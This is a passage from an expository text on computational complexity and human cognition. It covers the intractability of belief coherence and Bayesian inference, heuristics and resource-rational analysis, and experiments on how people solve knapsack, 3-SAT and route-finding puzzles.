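The guarantee also applies only to a division's score, while a theory of belief has to explain which propositions a person accepts. Since 0.878 of 17 is 14.9, all three of Sam's best divisions meet the guarantee. But the first two disagree about four of the five propositions. One would lead Sam to wait for Maya to buy a new phone, and the other would lead Sam to apologize. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of "approximately right": an answer whose score is close to the best,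 one that contains nearly the same beliefs as the best answer, and one that is likely to be exactly right.

Finding a set of beliefs that nearly matches the best one is as hard as finding the best one. Suppose an efficient method never got more than ten beliefs wrong. We could give it eleven separate copies of the same network as a single problem. With at most ten mistakes, it would solve at least one copy perfectly, and we could identify that copy by comparing scores. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem exactly. The same argument applies to any problem whose instances can be combined in this way, which van Rooij and colleagues believe is true of many theories of cognition.

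### From accepting beliefs to weighing them

Coherence theorists sort beliefs into two piles, but people are surer of some beliefs than of others. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* describes a disagreement among legal scholars, some of whom think jurors should weigh probabilities, while others think this neglects how jurors actually reach decisions. On the Bayesian theory, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$ is

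$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose Maya's phone is broken 2 per cent of the time and she leaves one message in ten unanswered when it works. Of 1,000 messages, 20 reach a broken phone and go unanswered, and 98 of the other 980 also go unanswered. The probability that her phone is broken if she has not replied is therefore 20/118, or about 17 per cent.

Such sums are easy for one hypothesis and one piece of evidence. Someone with opinions about 30 yes/no facts that may affect one another in any way needs a probability for each of the $2^{30}$ combinations, which is over a billion numbers. A Bayesian network avoids this by recording only direct influences. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, its probability needs at most $2^3 = 8$ numbers, one for each combination of those three, so 30 facts need at most 240. The probability of any complete combination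 is the product of one number for each fact:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_{30}) = \prod_{i=1}^{30} P(x_i \mid \text{direct influences on } x_i).$$

The network solves the problem of storage, but finding the probability of a single fact may still mean adding up the products for hundreds of millions of combinations. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation is NP-hard, so no shortcut works for every network unless P equals NP. We can see why by writing a 3-SAT problem as a network:

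1. Let each variable of the problem be the toss of a fair coin.
2. Add a fact for each condition, true exactly when the coins meet it.
3. Join these facts in a chain, ending in a fact that is true only if the coins meet every condition.

The probability of the last fact is the proportion of settings that solve the problem. It is above zero exactly when a solution exists. Its exact value also gives the number of solutions, which seems to be harder to compute than whether there are any.

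Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating these probabilities is NP-hard. An addition to the network shows how this can happen. Take a problem with $n$ variables, each set by a coin toss, and toss one extra coin. A bell rings if the extra coin lands heads and the variables' coins solve the problem, or if the extra coin lands tails and $n+10$ further coins all land heads. Once we hear the bell, we want the probability that the extra coin landed heads. If the problem has no solution, this probability is 0. If it has at least one, heads is at least 1,024 times as likely as tails, so the probability is above 0.999. An estimate that was wrong by 0.4 would still tell us whether the problem has a solution.

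People could avoid some of this work by remembering how facts bear on each other in both directions without working out a full set of probabilities, but these beliefs may conflict. For example, Sam may think that Maya is nine times as likely to stay silent when she is angry, and also that her silence is no clue to whether she is angry. No assignment of probabilities makes both true. Emerson (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* that detecting such conflicts is intractable when there are many variables and a compact formula or program supplies the probabilities. The problem is as hard as any in NP if no probability is zero, and PSPACE-complete otherwise. Emerson's subject is machine learning, but a mind that stores its expectations compactly faces the same problem.

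### Networks that are almost trees

Some networks are easy to compute with. Suppose 30 facts form a chain, each depending only on the one before. We can start with the first fact and work out the probability of each later one from that of its predecessor. Each of the 29 steps takes four multiplications, so the whole chain takes 116.

Treewidth measures how far a network departs from this simple kind of structure. We cover the network with overlapping groups of facts, so that for each fact, some group contains both it and everything that directly influences it. The groups must form a tree, and the groups that contain any given fact must be connected within it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. A chain has treewidth 1, because pairs of neighbours are enough. The network of five facts about Maya has treewidth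 2, because "no reply" has to share a group with both of its possible causes.

The standard algorithm works through one group at a time and considers every combination of the facts in it. Its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the number of facts. For 30 yes/no facts, the number of combinations is at most:

| Treewidth | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
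| 3 | 480 |
| 10 | 61,440 |
| 20 | 63 million |

Engineers who build such networks therefore try to limit the number of direct influences on each fact. That helps but isn't enough. In a 20-by-20 grid where each fact depends only on its neighbours to the left and above, no fact has more than two direct influences, yet the treewidth is at least 20.

In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued that low treewidth is necessary as well as sufficient for efficient inference by an algorithm that has to handle arbitrary networks. They translated constraint problems into Bayesian networks of nearly the same treewidth, then used an earlier theorem to show that the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false if the exponent in the running time grew much more slowly than the treewidth. The hypothesis is widely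 believed but unproven, so their theorem rules out such an algorithm only if the hypothesis is true.

The translation still works, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The problem of finding $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people becomes a network in which $k$ of the variables each stand for a chosen person and have $n$ possible values. The shape of the network depends only on $k$. An algorithm whose running time was a fixed power of the network's size, multiplied by any factor that depended only on its shape, would solve the friendship problem in time $f(k) \times n^c$. That would contradict FPT ≠ W[1], which is still a reasonable assumption. This gives good reason to think that some networks of high treewidth are hard, but not that the exponent has to grow almost as fast as the treewidth. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*,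 give evidence, based on a different conjecture, that the memory needed grows exponentially with treewidth.

A Bayesian can use the standard algorithm to argue that people reason well about networks of low treewidth, which would fit FPT-Cognition. Finding the single most probable explanation of everything observed requires more than low treewidth. According to Kwisthout (2015), it is tractable if the treewidth is small, each variable has few possible values and the best explanation is highly probable. This suggests that people should do well when the best explanation is highly probable, which an experimenter could test by varying that probability. The effect of treewidth is harder to test, because we would first have to map what someone believes about the influences among many facts.

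### Evidence that is hard to read

The hard networks above contain many facts, but Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that a Bayesian can face an intractable problem with only two possible states of the world, two actions and two signals. This reasoner knows exactly how the signals arise but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state. An investor, for instance, may understand how a company's accounts, managers and auditors produce its annual report without knowing how often a failing company would produce that report.

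Suppose that someone has heard a forecast and must choose whether to carry an umbrella, with these payoffs:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | 8 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 2 | 10 |

Carrying the umbrella every day guarantees 60 per cent of the best payoff, because it earns 6 out of a possible 10 on dry days and the maximum of 8 in the rain. Leaving it at home guarantees only 25 per cent. Liu proved that if P differs from NP, no efficient method without random choices can guarantee more than 60 per cent for every forecast and every process that might produce it. Someone who chose by tossing a suitably weighted coin could guarantee an average of 74 per cent without hearing the forecast, and a similar barrier applies above that. Always choosing the best action is also intractable unless one action is best in every state, which follows from a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP.

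The problem is hard partly because the person must do well after every signal. If it rains 30 per cent of the time, someone who always leaves the umbrella at home earns 7.6 on average, or 81 per cent of what they would earn if they always knew the weather. Under a stronger assumption that cryptographers also rely on, guaranteeing a higher percentage of the Bayesian's average is still hard in general. But it becomes easy if the number of possible signals is modest. The person can then simulate the process many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and choose accordingly. They could also use a memory of past forecasts and the weather that followed instead of simulations. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible signals, so the method fails when nearly every signal is new.

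Liu stresses that these are worst cases and that particular processes may be easy to interpret. He also suggests that someone who wants to mislead could design a hard one. This difficulty doesn't explain the mistakes people make on small problems. Liu cites David Grether's 1980 experiments, in which people gave too little weight to how common each possibility was before the evidence, especially if they had little experience or little money at stake. Someone who makes that mistake about Maya will be much too sure that her phone is broken, although the correct answer takes a few lines of arithmetic.

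### Approximation by sampling

Many Bayesians accept that exact calculation is infeasible and propose that the mind draws samples instead. The simplest version simulates the network repeatedly and keeps only the runs that match what the person has observed. If the phone is broken in 30 per cent of those runs, the person is about 30 per cent confident that it is broken. With unlimited time, this method gives the Bayesian answer.

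Sampling that keeps only the runs matching the observations may give no answer in limited time. If someone has observed 20 unrelated facts, each as likely to be true as false, only about one run in a million matches, so at 100 runs a second the first match would take roughly three hours. Better sampling methods waste fewer runs, but Dagum and Luby's result applies to all of them. Van Rooij and colleagues add that if an efficient method could give the exact answer to an NP-hard problem with reasonably high probability, theorists would have to give up a widely held assumption about randomized algorithms.

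Researchers who build sampling models often find that these models run quickly and perform well. Van Rooij and colleagues don't dispute this, but explain that the theory overgeneralises and the models succeed only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. That is a fair description, but it means that the hardness results are not evidence against a sampling model on the inputs used to test it.

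### Rules of thumb

The second reply is to use a method that isn't guaranteed to find the best division. For coherence, Thagard and Verbeurgt prefer an artificial neural network. Each proposition becomes a unit, supporting links make units excite each other, and conflicts make them inhibit each other. All the units start with the same weak activation and adjust to one another until they stop changing, and the network accepts the propositions whose units end up active. The network isn't guaranteed to stop changing either, but it settled within 200 rounds on every case they had tried, including some with more than 150 propositions. The activations also correlated strongly with how confident people said they were.

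A simpler method is to consider propositions one at a time and never revisit a decision. Suppose Sam has accepted that Maya hasn't replied and thinks of anger first. Accepting it satisfies a link worth 4, so Sam accepts it. When the broken phone comes to mind, accepting it would satisfy a link worth 5, but rejecting it satisfies the conflict, worth 6. Sam therefore rejects it, accepts the joke, rejects the rain and ends up with a score of 16. If the phone had come to mind first, Sam would have reached 17 by the same method. Thagard and Verbeurgt think people may reason a little like this because attention and memory are limited.

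The method plausibly describes someone jumping to a conclusion, but it contradicts the theory it is supposed to implement. The theory predicts that Sam will blame the phone, and the method predicts that Sam will blame the joke, so no experiment can support both. Van Rooij and Wright made this objection to Thagard and Verbeurgt's model in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) extended it to the many theorists who combine an intractable theory with a rule of thumb, in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*. They argue that if people use the rule, the theory should describe the function that the rule computes.

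The objection is right about what people compute. How much it matters depends on how often the two functions differ on the problems people meet. A theory that gives the right answer in nineteen cases out of twenty may still be worth keeping while researchers look for a better one. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intractable theory can be a useful working hypothesis, as long as researchers don't treat its intractability as permanently irrelevant.

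Gerd Gigerenzer avoids the contradiction by dropping the ideal. On his account, people have a toolbox of simple rules, each of which works well in the right environment. One of these, take-the-best, chooses between two options by looking at one cue at a time. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might check first whether only one has a top football team, then whether only one is a capital, and stop at the first cue that tells them apart. The rule is very fast to use, but it works well only if the cues come in a good order, and 20 cues have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the best order is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to come within any fixed factor of the best. In 2018 Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and others reached a similar conclusion about adapting a whole toolbox to an environment.

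Gigerenzer can answer that people don't need the best order of cues. Ranking cues by how often each is right on its own takes little work, and people can also copy a good order from others. This makes the account tractable, but it weakens the claim that people's rules suit their environment, since researchers then have to show case by case that the easy order is good enough.

### Behaving as if

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed that theorists could work out what the mind computes by asking what would be best for it to compute. The theorist specifies a person's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about the limits on computation, derives the best behaviour and compares it with the data. Anderson called the assumptions about limits "the true Achilles heel of the rationalist enterprise". Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who have applied the approach to reasoning, observed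 that the theorist will sometimes make no such assumptions.

They defend this with a comparison Marr had used. Aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, but birds don't know aerodynamics, and the difficulty of aerodynamic calculations doesn't stop them from flying. People may likewise behave as if they had calculated the best response without actually calculating it. Economists often treat their own theories this way.

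Van Rooij and colleagues reply that "as if" could mean several things, none of which removes the problem:

- The mind might reach the answer by a physical process that isn't a computation. People have claimed that soap films and folding proteins solve NP-hard problems in this way, but no such claim has survived examination.
- The calculation might be unconscious, or look nothing like probability theory. An NP-hardness result applies to every algorithm, conscious or not.
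- Evolution or learning might have done the work in advance. If they only chose which function the mind computes, the mind still has to compute it. If they stored all the answers, the mind would need an answer for every situation, including new ones, much like the table of every conversation.

The remaining meanings of "as if", rules of thumb and approximation, have the problems already described. The argument is convincing against anyone who uses "as if" to end the discussion, because a person who gives the best answer to every instance has solved an NP-hard problem, whatever method they used. It is weaker against someone who claims only that people give the best answers in ordinary situations.

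Van Rooij and colleagues accept that narrower claim, provided the theorist says which situations are ordinary. They compare this to bird flight, which also fails in some storms. They recommend adding a tractability check to Anderson's method. If the best behaviour is intractable to compute, the theorist restricts the theory to normal inputs in which some parameter is small, as with the pizza toppings. People then behave as if they computed the general function, because the restricted function gives the same answers in normal situations.

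Conflicts between propositions are what make it hard to find the most coherent set of beliefs, so we can use the number of conflicts as the parameter. If there are $k$ conflicts, at most $2k$ propositions take part in them, and we can try every way of accepting and rejecting those. In each case only supporting links remain, so dividing the other propositions into accepted and rejected is a minimum-cut problem, which has fast algorithms. Fifty propositions with five conflicts require at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases instead of about $10^{15}$. People may therefore find the most coherent set of beliefs when few propositions conflict. A researcher could test this by asking people which propositions they think rule each other out and checking whether their judgments get worse as the number of conflicts grows.

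### The best use of limited resources

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, puts the limits on computation into the definition of the best behaviour. People are not supposed to find the best answer. They are supposed to use the procedure $h$ that gives the best balance between the value of its answers and what it costs to run:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(\text{expected value of } h\text{'s answers} - \text{expected cost of running } h\big).$$

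Suppose, for example, that a person must choose between two options, one of which is right with probability 0.7. The person draws samples that favour each option in proportion to its probability, then chooses the option that most samples favour.

| Samples | Chance of choosing the right option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58 per cent |
| 3 | 61 per cent |
| 5 | 63 per cent |
| unlimited | 70 per cent |

In the time it takes to draw five samples for one decision, a person could make five decisions from one sample each. The five decisions would yield 2.9 correct answers on average, and the single decision 0.63. Edward Vul and colleagues argued from calculations like this that one or a few samples are often the best choice, even though they lead to many errors. On this view, an error is not in itself evidence that people reason badly.

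This is a better reply to the charge of intractability than "as if" is. The theory says that people use a procedure that takes little computation, and it predicts the answers the procedure gives, including the wrong ones. But the example assumes that each sample takes little computation to draw. Drawing a sample from the right probabilities is itself intractable in general, so defenders of the theory still need a reason to think that the problem in question is one of the easy ones.

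A second difficulty is that finding the best procedure may be much harder than the original problem, since there are $2^{100}$ programs only 100 bits long. Lieder and Griffiths can reply that the theorist, not the person, works out the best procedure, and that evolution, learning and practice bring people close to it. This again appeals to work done in advance, but it is more reasonable here, because a person can use the same procedure on new problems without storing any answers. But the hardness results also apply to evolution and learning, so neither can be relied on to find the best of so many procedures. They may find a good one, but then predictions have to come from a theory of how people learn.

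If the choice is only how many samples to draw, there are few options, and trial and error is enough to compare them. The theory then predicts that people will take more samples when mistakes have worse consequences and fewer when time is more valuable. This prediction doesn't depend on any claim about complexity.

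## Solving knapsack and route-finding puzzles

Researchers seldom know exactly which problem people are solving when they revise a belief or order a pizza. In the laboratory, researchers can set an NP-hard problem, define the best answer, and record how often people find it and how long they take. Most such experiments ask people to solve the knapsack problem or to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. A group at the University of Melbourne has run many of them.

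### Packing a knapsack

The usual version of the knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within the knapsack's capacity.

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.60 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 1.60 |

The greedy rule takes the item with the most value per unit of weight, then the next best that still fits, and so on. Here it takes A, which leaves no room for B or C, and ends with a value of 10. The best choice is B and C, which fill the knapsack exactly and are worth 16.

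In 1975 the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni published a method that starts from every possible set of $k$ items, fills the remaining space greedily each time, and keeps the best result. With $k = 0$ this is the greedy rule. With $k = 1$ there are three starting points, and starting from B leads to B and C. The Sahni-k of an instance is the smallest $k$ for which the method finds the best answer, so for these three items it is 1.

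*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items and a capacity of 265. The greedy rule picks five items worth 322 in total. The best knapsack contains only three, worth 141, 160 and 74, for a total of 375. If we start from any one or two of those three and continue greedily, small items with slightly better value-to-weight ratios take up the capacity that the others need. Sahni-k is therefore 3, and the method has to work through 120 starting sets, compared with 10 for $k = 1$ and 45 for $k = 2$.

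### Twenty people and eight knapsacks

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack puzzles of 10 to 12 items, with two four-minute attempts at each. Participants clicked on items to add or remove them while the screen showed the total value and weight. They earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

Participants found the best knapsack in 37.4 per cent of attempts, with success rates ranging from 74.4 per cent on the easiest puzzle to 2.7 per cent on the hardest. Someone who tried full knapsacks at random would have succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. Success fell as Sahni-k rose. According to Bossaerts and colleagues, about 77 per cent of participants solved the puzzles with a Sahni-k of 0, and about 7 per cent solved those with a Sahni-k of 4.

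Debrah Meloso, Jernej Copic and Peter Bossaerts had already found a relation between Sahni-k and success in 2009, among 124 people who attempted the same eight puzzles. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that some of these puzzles are reliably harder than others, but any other feature that happened to correlate with Sahni-k in this set would also have shown a similar relation to success in both studies.

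Participants' searches partly resembled Sahni's method. They tended to start with the items that had the most value per unit of weight, then looked for improvements by swapping. On puzzles with a high Sahni-k, people who swapped several items at once did better. But participants rarely reconsidered a wrong item they had put in early, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced how close they came to the best solution.

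They also searched slowly, trying an average of 14 different sets of items in just under three minutes, or about 12 seconds per set. In that time a person could try the ten starting points for $k = 1$ but not the 45 for $k = 2$. The puzzles had an average of 1,381 possible full knapsacks, and trying them all at that pace would have taken nearly five hours.

People look much better when measured by the value of their knapsacks, which averaged 97.4 per cent of the best possible. A randomly chosen full knapsack was worth 85.3 per cent, so people closed about four fifths of the gap between random packing and the best possible value. Good approximations to the knapsack problem are also easy to compute.

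A knapsack can be worth almost as much as the best one but hold very different items, just as a set of beliefs can be almost as coherent as the best one but contain very different beliefs. In the ten-item example, one knapsack is worth 372, just 3 less than the best, but shares only one item with it. This may help explain the odd result in the experiment that people came closest to the best value on the puzzles they solved least often.

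Many participants apparently didn't know when they had succeeded. Of those who found the best knapsack on their first attempt at a puzzle, 31.2 per cent failed to find it on the second. A person can easily check that a knapsack is worth at least 370, but to be sure that it is the best one, they have to rule out all the others. This also makes it hard to know when to stop. On average, the value of participants' knapsacks soon stopped rising, and participants spent most of their time searching without further gain. This is hard to reconcile with resource-rational analysis, unless people overestimated their chances of finding something better.

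### The boundary between solvable and unsolvable

Sahni-k measures the work that one method requires, but people don't all use the same method. In Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment, each person looked at an average of 3.6 per cent of the possible contents of a knapsack, while all 20 people together covered 42.1 per cent. A measure that didn't depend on the method would be more useful.

Typical-case complexity is such a measure. It is the average difficulty of random instances that are equally constrained. 3-SAT is a convenient example, because each condition on three variables rules out exactly one in eight of the possible settings. Five true/false variables have 32 settings. The number that should survive, on average, depends on how many random conditions we add:

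| Conditions | Conditions per variable | Settings that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 7 | 0.3 |

With 10 conditions there are many solutions, so almost any sensible attempt finds one. With 35 conditions there is usually no solution, and contradictions soon appear. Puzzles in between are hard because a solver may search for a long time before finding out whether a solution exists. In very large random puzzles, the chance that a solution exists drops suddenly from almost 1 to almost 0 at about 4.27 conditions per variable. Algorithms take longest, on average, near this boundary. In puzzles with five variables the drop is gradual, and half have a solution at 4.8 conditions per variable.

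Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether people find the same instances hard. They turned 3-SAT into a puzzle about light bulbs, each with three switches underneath, and asked participants whether the switches could be set to light every bulb. Other participants saw a map of 20 cities and had to say whether there was a tour no longer than a given length. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment, in which participants decided whether some set of items could reach a target value without exceeding the knapsack's capacity.

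In all three problems, people were less accurate near the boundary. The last column of the table refers to a different measure, the distance between the target and the best possible result.

| Problem | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Fall in the odds of a correct answer near the boundary | Variation in accuracy that the distance to the best result explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | about 4-fold | 47% |
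| Tour | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | about 8-fold | 74% |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | about 5-fold | 17% |

*Computational complexity of decisions*, Franco's doctoral thesis (2021), reports that people in the earlier knapsack experiment answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time near the boundary and 91 or 92 per cent of the time away from it. When people could choose how long to spend, they also took longer over the harder puzzles, by about 5 seconds for tours and, after allowing for the number of conditions, about 16 seconds for 3-SAT.

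The distance to the best result predicts accuracy on individual puzzles, whereas typical-case complexity gives only an average for many random puzzles. Suppose the shortest tour of a map is 3,700 units long. If the limit is 4,400, a fairly inefficient tour is enough to show the answer is yes. If the limit is 3,750, the person needs to find an almost perfect tour. For 3-SAT the measure is less informative because every puzzle with a solution has a distance of zero.

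People spent more effort on unsolvable puzzles when the target was only just out of reach. Franco and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't try combinations at random, since a random search would take equally long whenever there was no solution. They suggest that people use logic to rule out many combinations at once.

But people could also have produced this pattern by estimating. Someone who can usually draw a tour within 5 per cent of the shortest can safely answer "no" when the limit is 15 per cent below the shortest possible length, because their best tour will be far too long. When the limit is 2 per cent above or below the shortest length, the same person will often be wrong. The distance between the limit and the best result would then predict errors for much the same reason that people find it hard to say which of two similar weights is heavier. This explanation suits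 tours best, since people can judge their length by eye, and tours are also the puzzles for which the distance explains most of the variation.

### Number of items, arithmetic, memory and effort

The simplest rival explanation for the results is that people do worse when there is more to look at. Murawski and Bossaerts found that success fell with the number of items as well as with Sahni-k, and with only eight puzzles they could not separate every influence. The later experiments are good evidence against this explanation, because every knapsack puzzle had six items and every map had 20 cities, yet people still did worse near the boundary. The 3-SAT puzzles varied in their number of conditions, but the effect remained after the researchers allowed for that.

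Arithmetic may also make some knapsack puzzles harder. To use the greedy rule, people have to compare ratios of value to weight, which is difficult when valuable items are also heavy. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people solved such puzzles less often, but couldn't separate this effect from that of Sahni-k.

An experiment with monkeys suggests that arithmetic is at most part of the explanation. In *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, Hong and Stauffer (2023) taught two rhesus macaques that 11 pictures stood for different amounts of juice, from 0.1 to 0.7 millilitres. On each trial, a monkey saw five of the pictures on a touchscreen and had five seconds to choose as many as it liked. It received the juice if the total was 0.8 millilitres or less; otherwise it received nothing and had to wait.

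An item's value is also its weight in this task, so nobody needs to divide one by the other. The greedy rule takes the largest item first, which can still be a mistake. If three of the pictures are worth 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35 millilitres, taking 0.5 first leaves no room for either of the others, which together would exactly reach the limit of 0.8.

The monkeys did better than chance on nearly all of the 462 possible sets of five pictures, but they did worse on sets that required more computation, with a moderate correlation for one monkey (−0.40) and a weak one for the other (−0.20). When a monkey's choices matched a method that compares combinations rather than the greedy rule, it waited longer before its first choice and chose the remaining items faster, as we would expect if it had worked out the combination in advance. Two animals are a small sample, but the researchers retrained both with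 new pictures and found that each monkey tended to use the same kind of method on the same combination of amounts.

Working memory is harder to rule out as an explanation. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that puzzles with a higher Sahni-k are harder because people have to keep more items in mind when they reconsider several at once. This may be how computational difficulty affects people rather than a separate explanation, since Sahni's method also needs more memory as $k$ rises.

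The evidence from memory tests is mixed. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, pooled two experiments with six-item knapsacks and found only weak relations between memory scores and success. Success correlated significantly only with mental arithmetic. In Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), *Not so smart?*, people who scored higher on a working-memory test solved more knapsack puzzles. A better test would ask people to remember something unrelated while they worked, as in the experiments on "more than half". If puzzles with a high Sahni-k are hard because of the memory they require, the extra load should reduce success most on the puzzles with the highest Sahni-k.

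Bowman and colleagues mainly studied stimulant drugs that healthy people take in the hope of working better, but their results also bear on whether people fail because they don't try hard enough. Forty people attempted eight knapsack puzzles, twice each, in four sessions at least a week apart. In one session they took a placebo, and in the others methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which.

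Participants solved 50.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the odds of success fell by a little over 40 per cent with each step in Sahni-k. The drugs made them work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt, so the easiest puzzles took them about as long as the hardest did on the placebo. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack.

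Yet people did not solve significantly more puzzles on the drugs than on the placebo, and their knapsacks were worth slightly less. Their first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching less systematically. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. So the errors do not seem to come mainly from a lack of effort, at least in people who already have a reason to do well.

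### Difficulty in the brain

In the 2024 study, Franco and colleagues also looked for signs of computational difficulty in the brain by scanning 20 people while each answered 56 yes/no knapsack puzzles with six items. Participants were right 78 per cent of the time on average, and their odds of being right were about a third as high near the boundary as elsewhere.

The researchers divided the 22 seconds that people had to solve each puzzle into four equal periods. They expected the harder puzzles to affect brain activity from early on, because a person can estimate how constrained a puzzle is by adding up the values and comparing the total with the target. They found no such effect in the first period, and in the second several regions were more active for the easier puzzles. The harder puzzles were associated with more activity only towards the end, in the anterior insula, the dorsal anterior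 cingulate cortex and parts of the intraparietal sulcus.

These regions belong to a network that is also more active when people have to remember more items or detect a fainter signal, tasks that are easy by the standards of complexity theory. The scans therefore show that puzzles near the boundary are demanding, as the errors already did, but give no sign of a response specific to NP-complete problems. The researchers accept that the late difference could also arise because people finish easy puzzles sooner.

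They also compared puzzles whose answer was yes with those whose answer was no. Theorists believe that for an NP-complete problem a yes answer always has a short proof but a no answer sometimes doesn't. The researchers therefore predicted more activity related to uncertainty when the answer was no, and late in the task they found it in the right anterior insula. But the belief is about how the length of a proof grows with the size of the problem. Six items have only 64 combinations, so a complete list of failures fits on one page. A simpler explanation is that people can be sure of the answer once they find a set that works, but not if they haven't found one.

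### Drawing a short tour

The travelling-salesperson problem seems to offer the best evidence that people can solve NP-hard problems well. Psychologists including James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod have shown people maps of cities and asked them to draw the shortest round trip. For maps of modest size, people quickly draw tours close to the shortest, which looks remarkable because 20 cities allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ different tours.

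Geometry partly explains how people find short tours. On a flat map, the shortest tour never crosses itself, because we can replace any two legs that cross with two that don't and get a shorter tour. For example, if four cities are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a tour that uses both diagonals and two sides has a length of about 4.83, while a tour around the edge has a length of 4. People can see crossings at a glance, so they can exclude an enormous number of bad tours without considering them one by one.

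Tours on a flat map are also easy to approximate. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that a polynomial-time method can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest. People who draw good tours on a map are therefore solving a problem that is easy even in the worst case, though their methods are nothing like Arora's and Mitchell's. If the distances can be arbitrary, like air fares, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P equals NP, as Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1976.

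Finding the shortest tour of cities on a flat map is NP-hard, but 20 cities are too few for that to matter much. A standard method that finds the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities takes about $20^2 \times 2^{20}$, or 420 million, steps, which a laptop can do easily but is far too many for a person.

Franco's thesis cites studies in which the number and clustering of cities on a map affected how well people found routes, and others in which people did better on the maps where simple algorithms also did better. Franco notes that nobody knows whether clustering would matter if people saw a table of distances instead of a map. An experiment with a table of air fares would better test whether people can cope with the hard version of the problem, because they could not rely on seeing where lines cross.

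### Predicting errors and setting limits

The experiments support the claim that measures of computational hardness predict how much effort people make and how often they go wrong. This is different from the claim that complexity classes limit what people can compute. Sahni-k predicted success in several samples, and people made more errors near the boundary in three different problems even though the size of the puzzles stayed the same. Estimation and memory may each account for some of this, but the measures are useful either way.

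The experiments hardly test the claim about limits, because the instances were small and the growth rate matters little at that size. One knapsack puzzle in the 2016 experiment had ten items and a capacity of 1,900. The table method that Kube applied to pixels would need about 19,000 entries for it, while checking every possible set of items would take only 1,024 steps. People failed at such puzzles because each step takes them several seconds and they lose track of what they have tried. They would have the same trouble with a long enough problem in P.

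Bossaerts and colleagues go further, arguing that since people do worse as complexity rises, complexity theory applies to human decisions and can be used against Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Savage assumed that a rational person can rank all available options consistently, but a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products, far too many for a shopper to rank every possible basket.

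In these experiments, most attempts to solve a knapsack problem with 10 to 12 items failed, which is evidence against the idea that people always pick the best option. This observed failure would damage Savage's theory just as much if P equalled NP. The supermarket argument, however, does depend on how quickly the required computation grows with the number of items. It also assumes, without support from any knapsack experiment, that shoppers' preferences are complicated enough to make the problem hard, as when pizza toppings interact.

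Franco's thesis uses "computational complexity" to mean the resources that a task requires, and distinguishes this from classes such as P and NP. Franco and colleagues also note that their measures apply to problems in P. For example, if each light bulb had two switches instead of three, the puzzle would be in P. A person could guess the position of one switch and follow the consequences, because whenever one of a bulb's two switches fails to light it, the other must. Random puzzles of this kind also have a boundary between solvable and unsolvable, at one bulb per switch variable. Difficulty near such a boundary therefore doesn't show that a problem is NP-hard.

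Comparing the two kinds of bulb puzzle as they grow would be a better test of whether complexity classes matter to people. If they do, people with pencil, paper and plenty of time should be able to solve larger and larger puzzles with two switches per bulb, but should soon fail as puzzles with three switches grow. The experiment would be awkward to run because a three-switch puzzle with 50 variables needs more than 200 bulbs to be near the boundary. The display in the 2022 experiment had room for at most 36, and some participants would give up before reading through a puzzle with 200.

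## Reasoning about what other people think

In the knapsack and route-finding experiments, people could see all the information they needed on the screen, but we have to infer what other people believe. Psychologists call the ability to do this theory of mind. These inferences can be nested. "Ahmed believes that I will pick him up at eight" is a first-order belief attribution, and "Trish thinks that Fernando knows about the party" is a second-order one. Children can usually make first-order attributions at about four and second-order ones between five and seven. Most adults can follow a story that requires third-order attributions, but several studies found that they do much worse at the fourth order and above.

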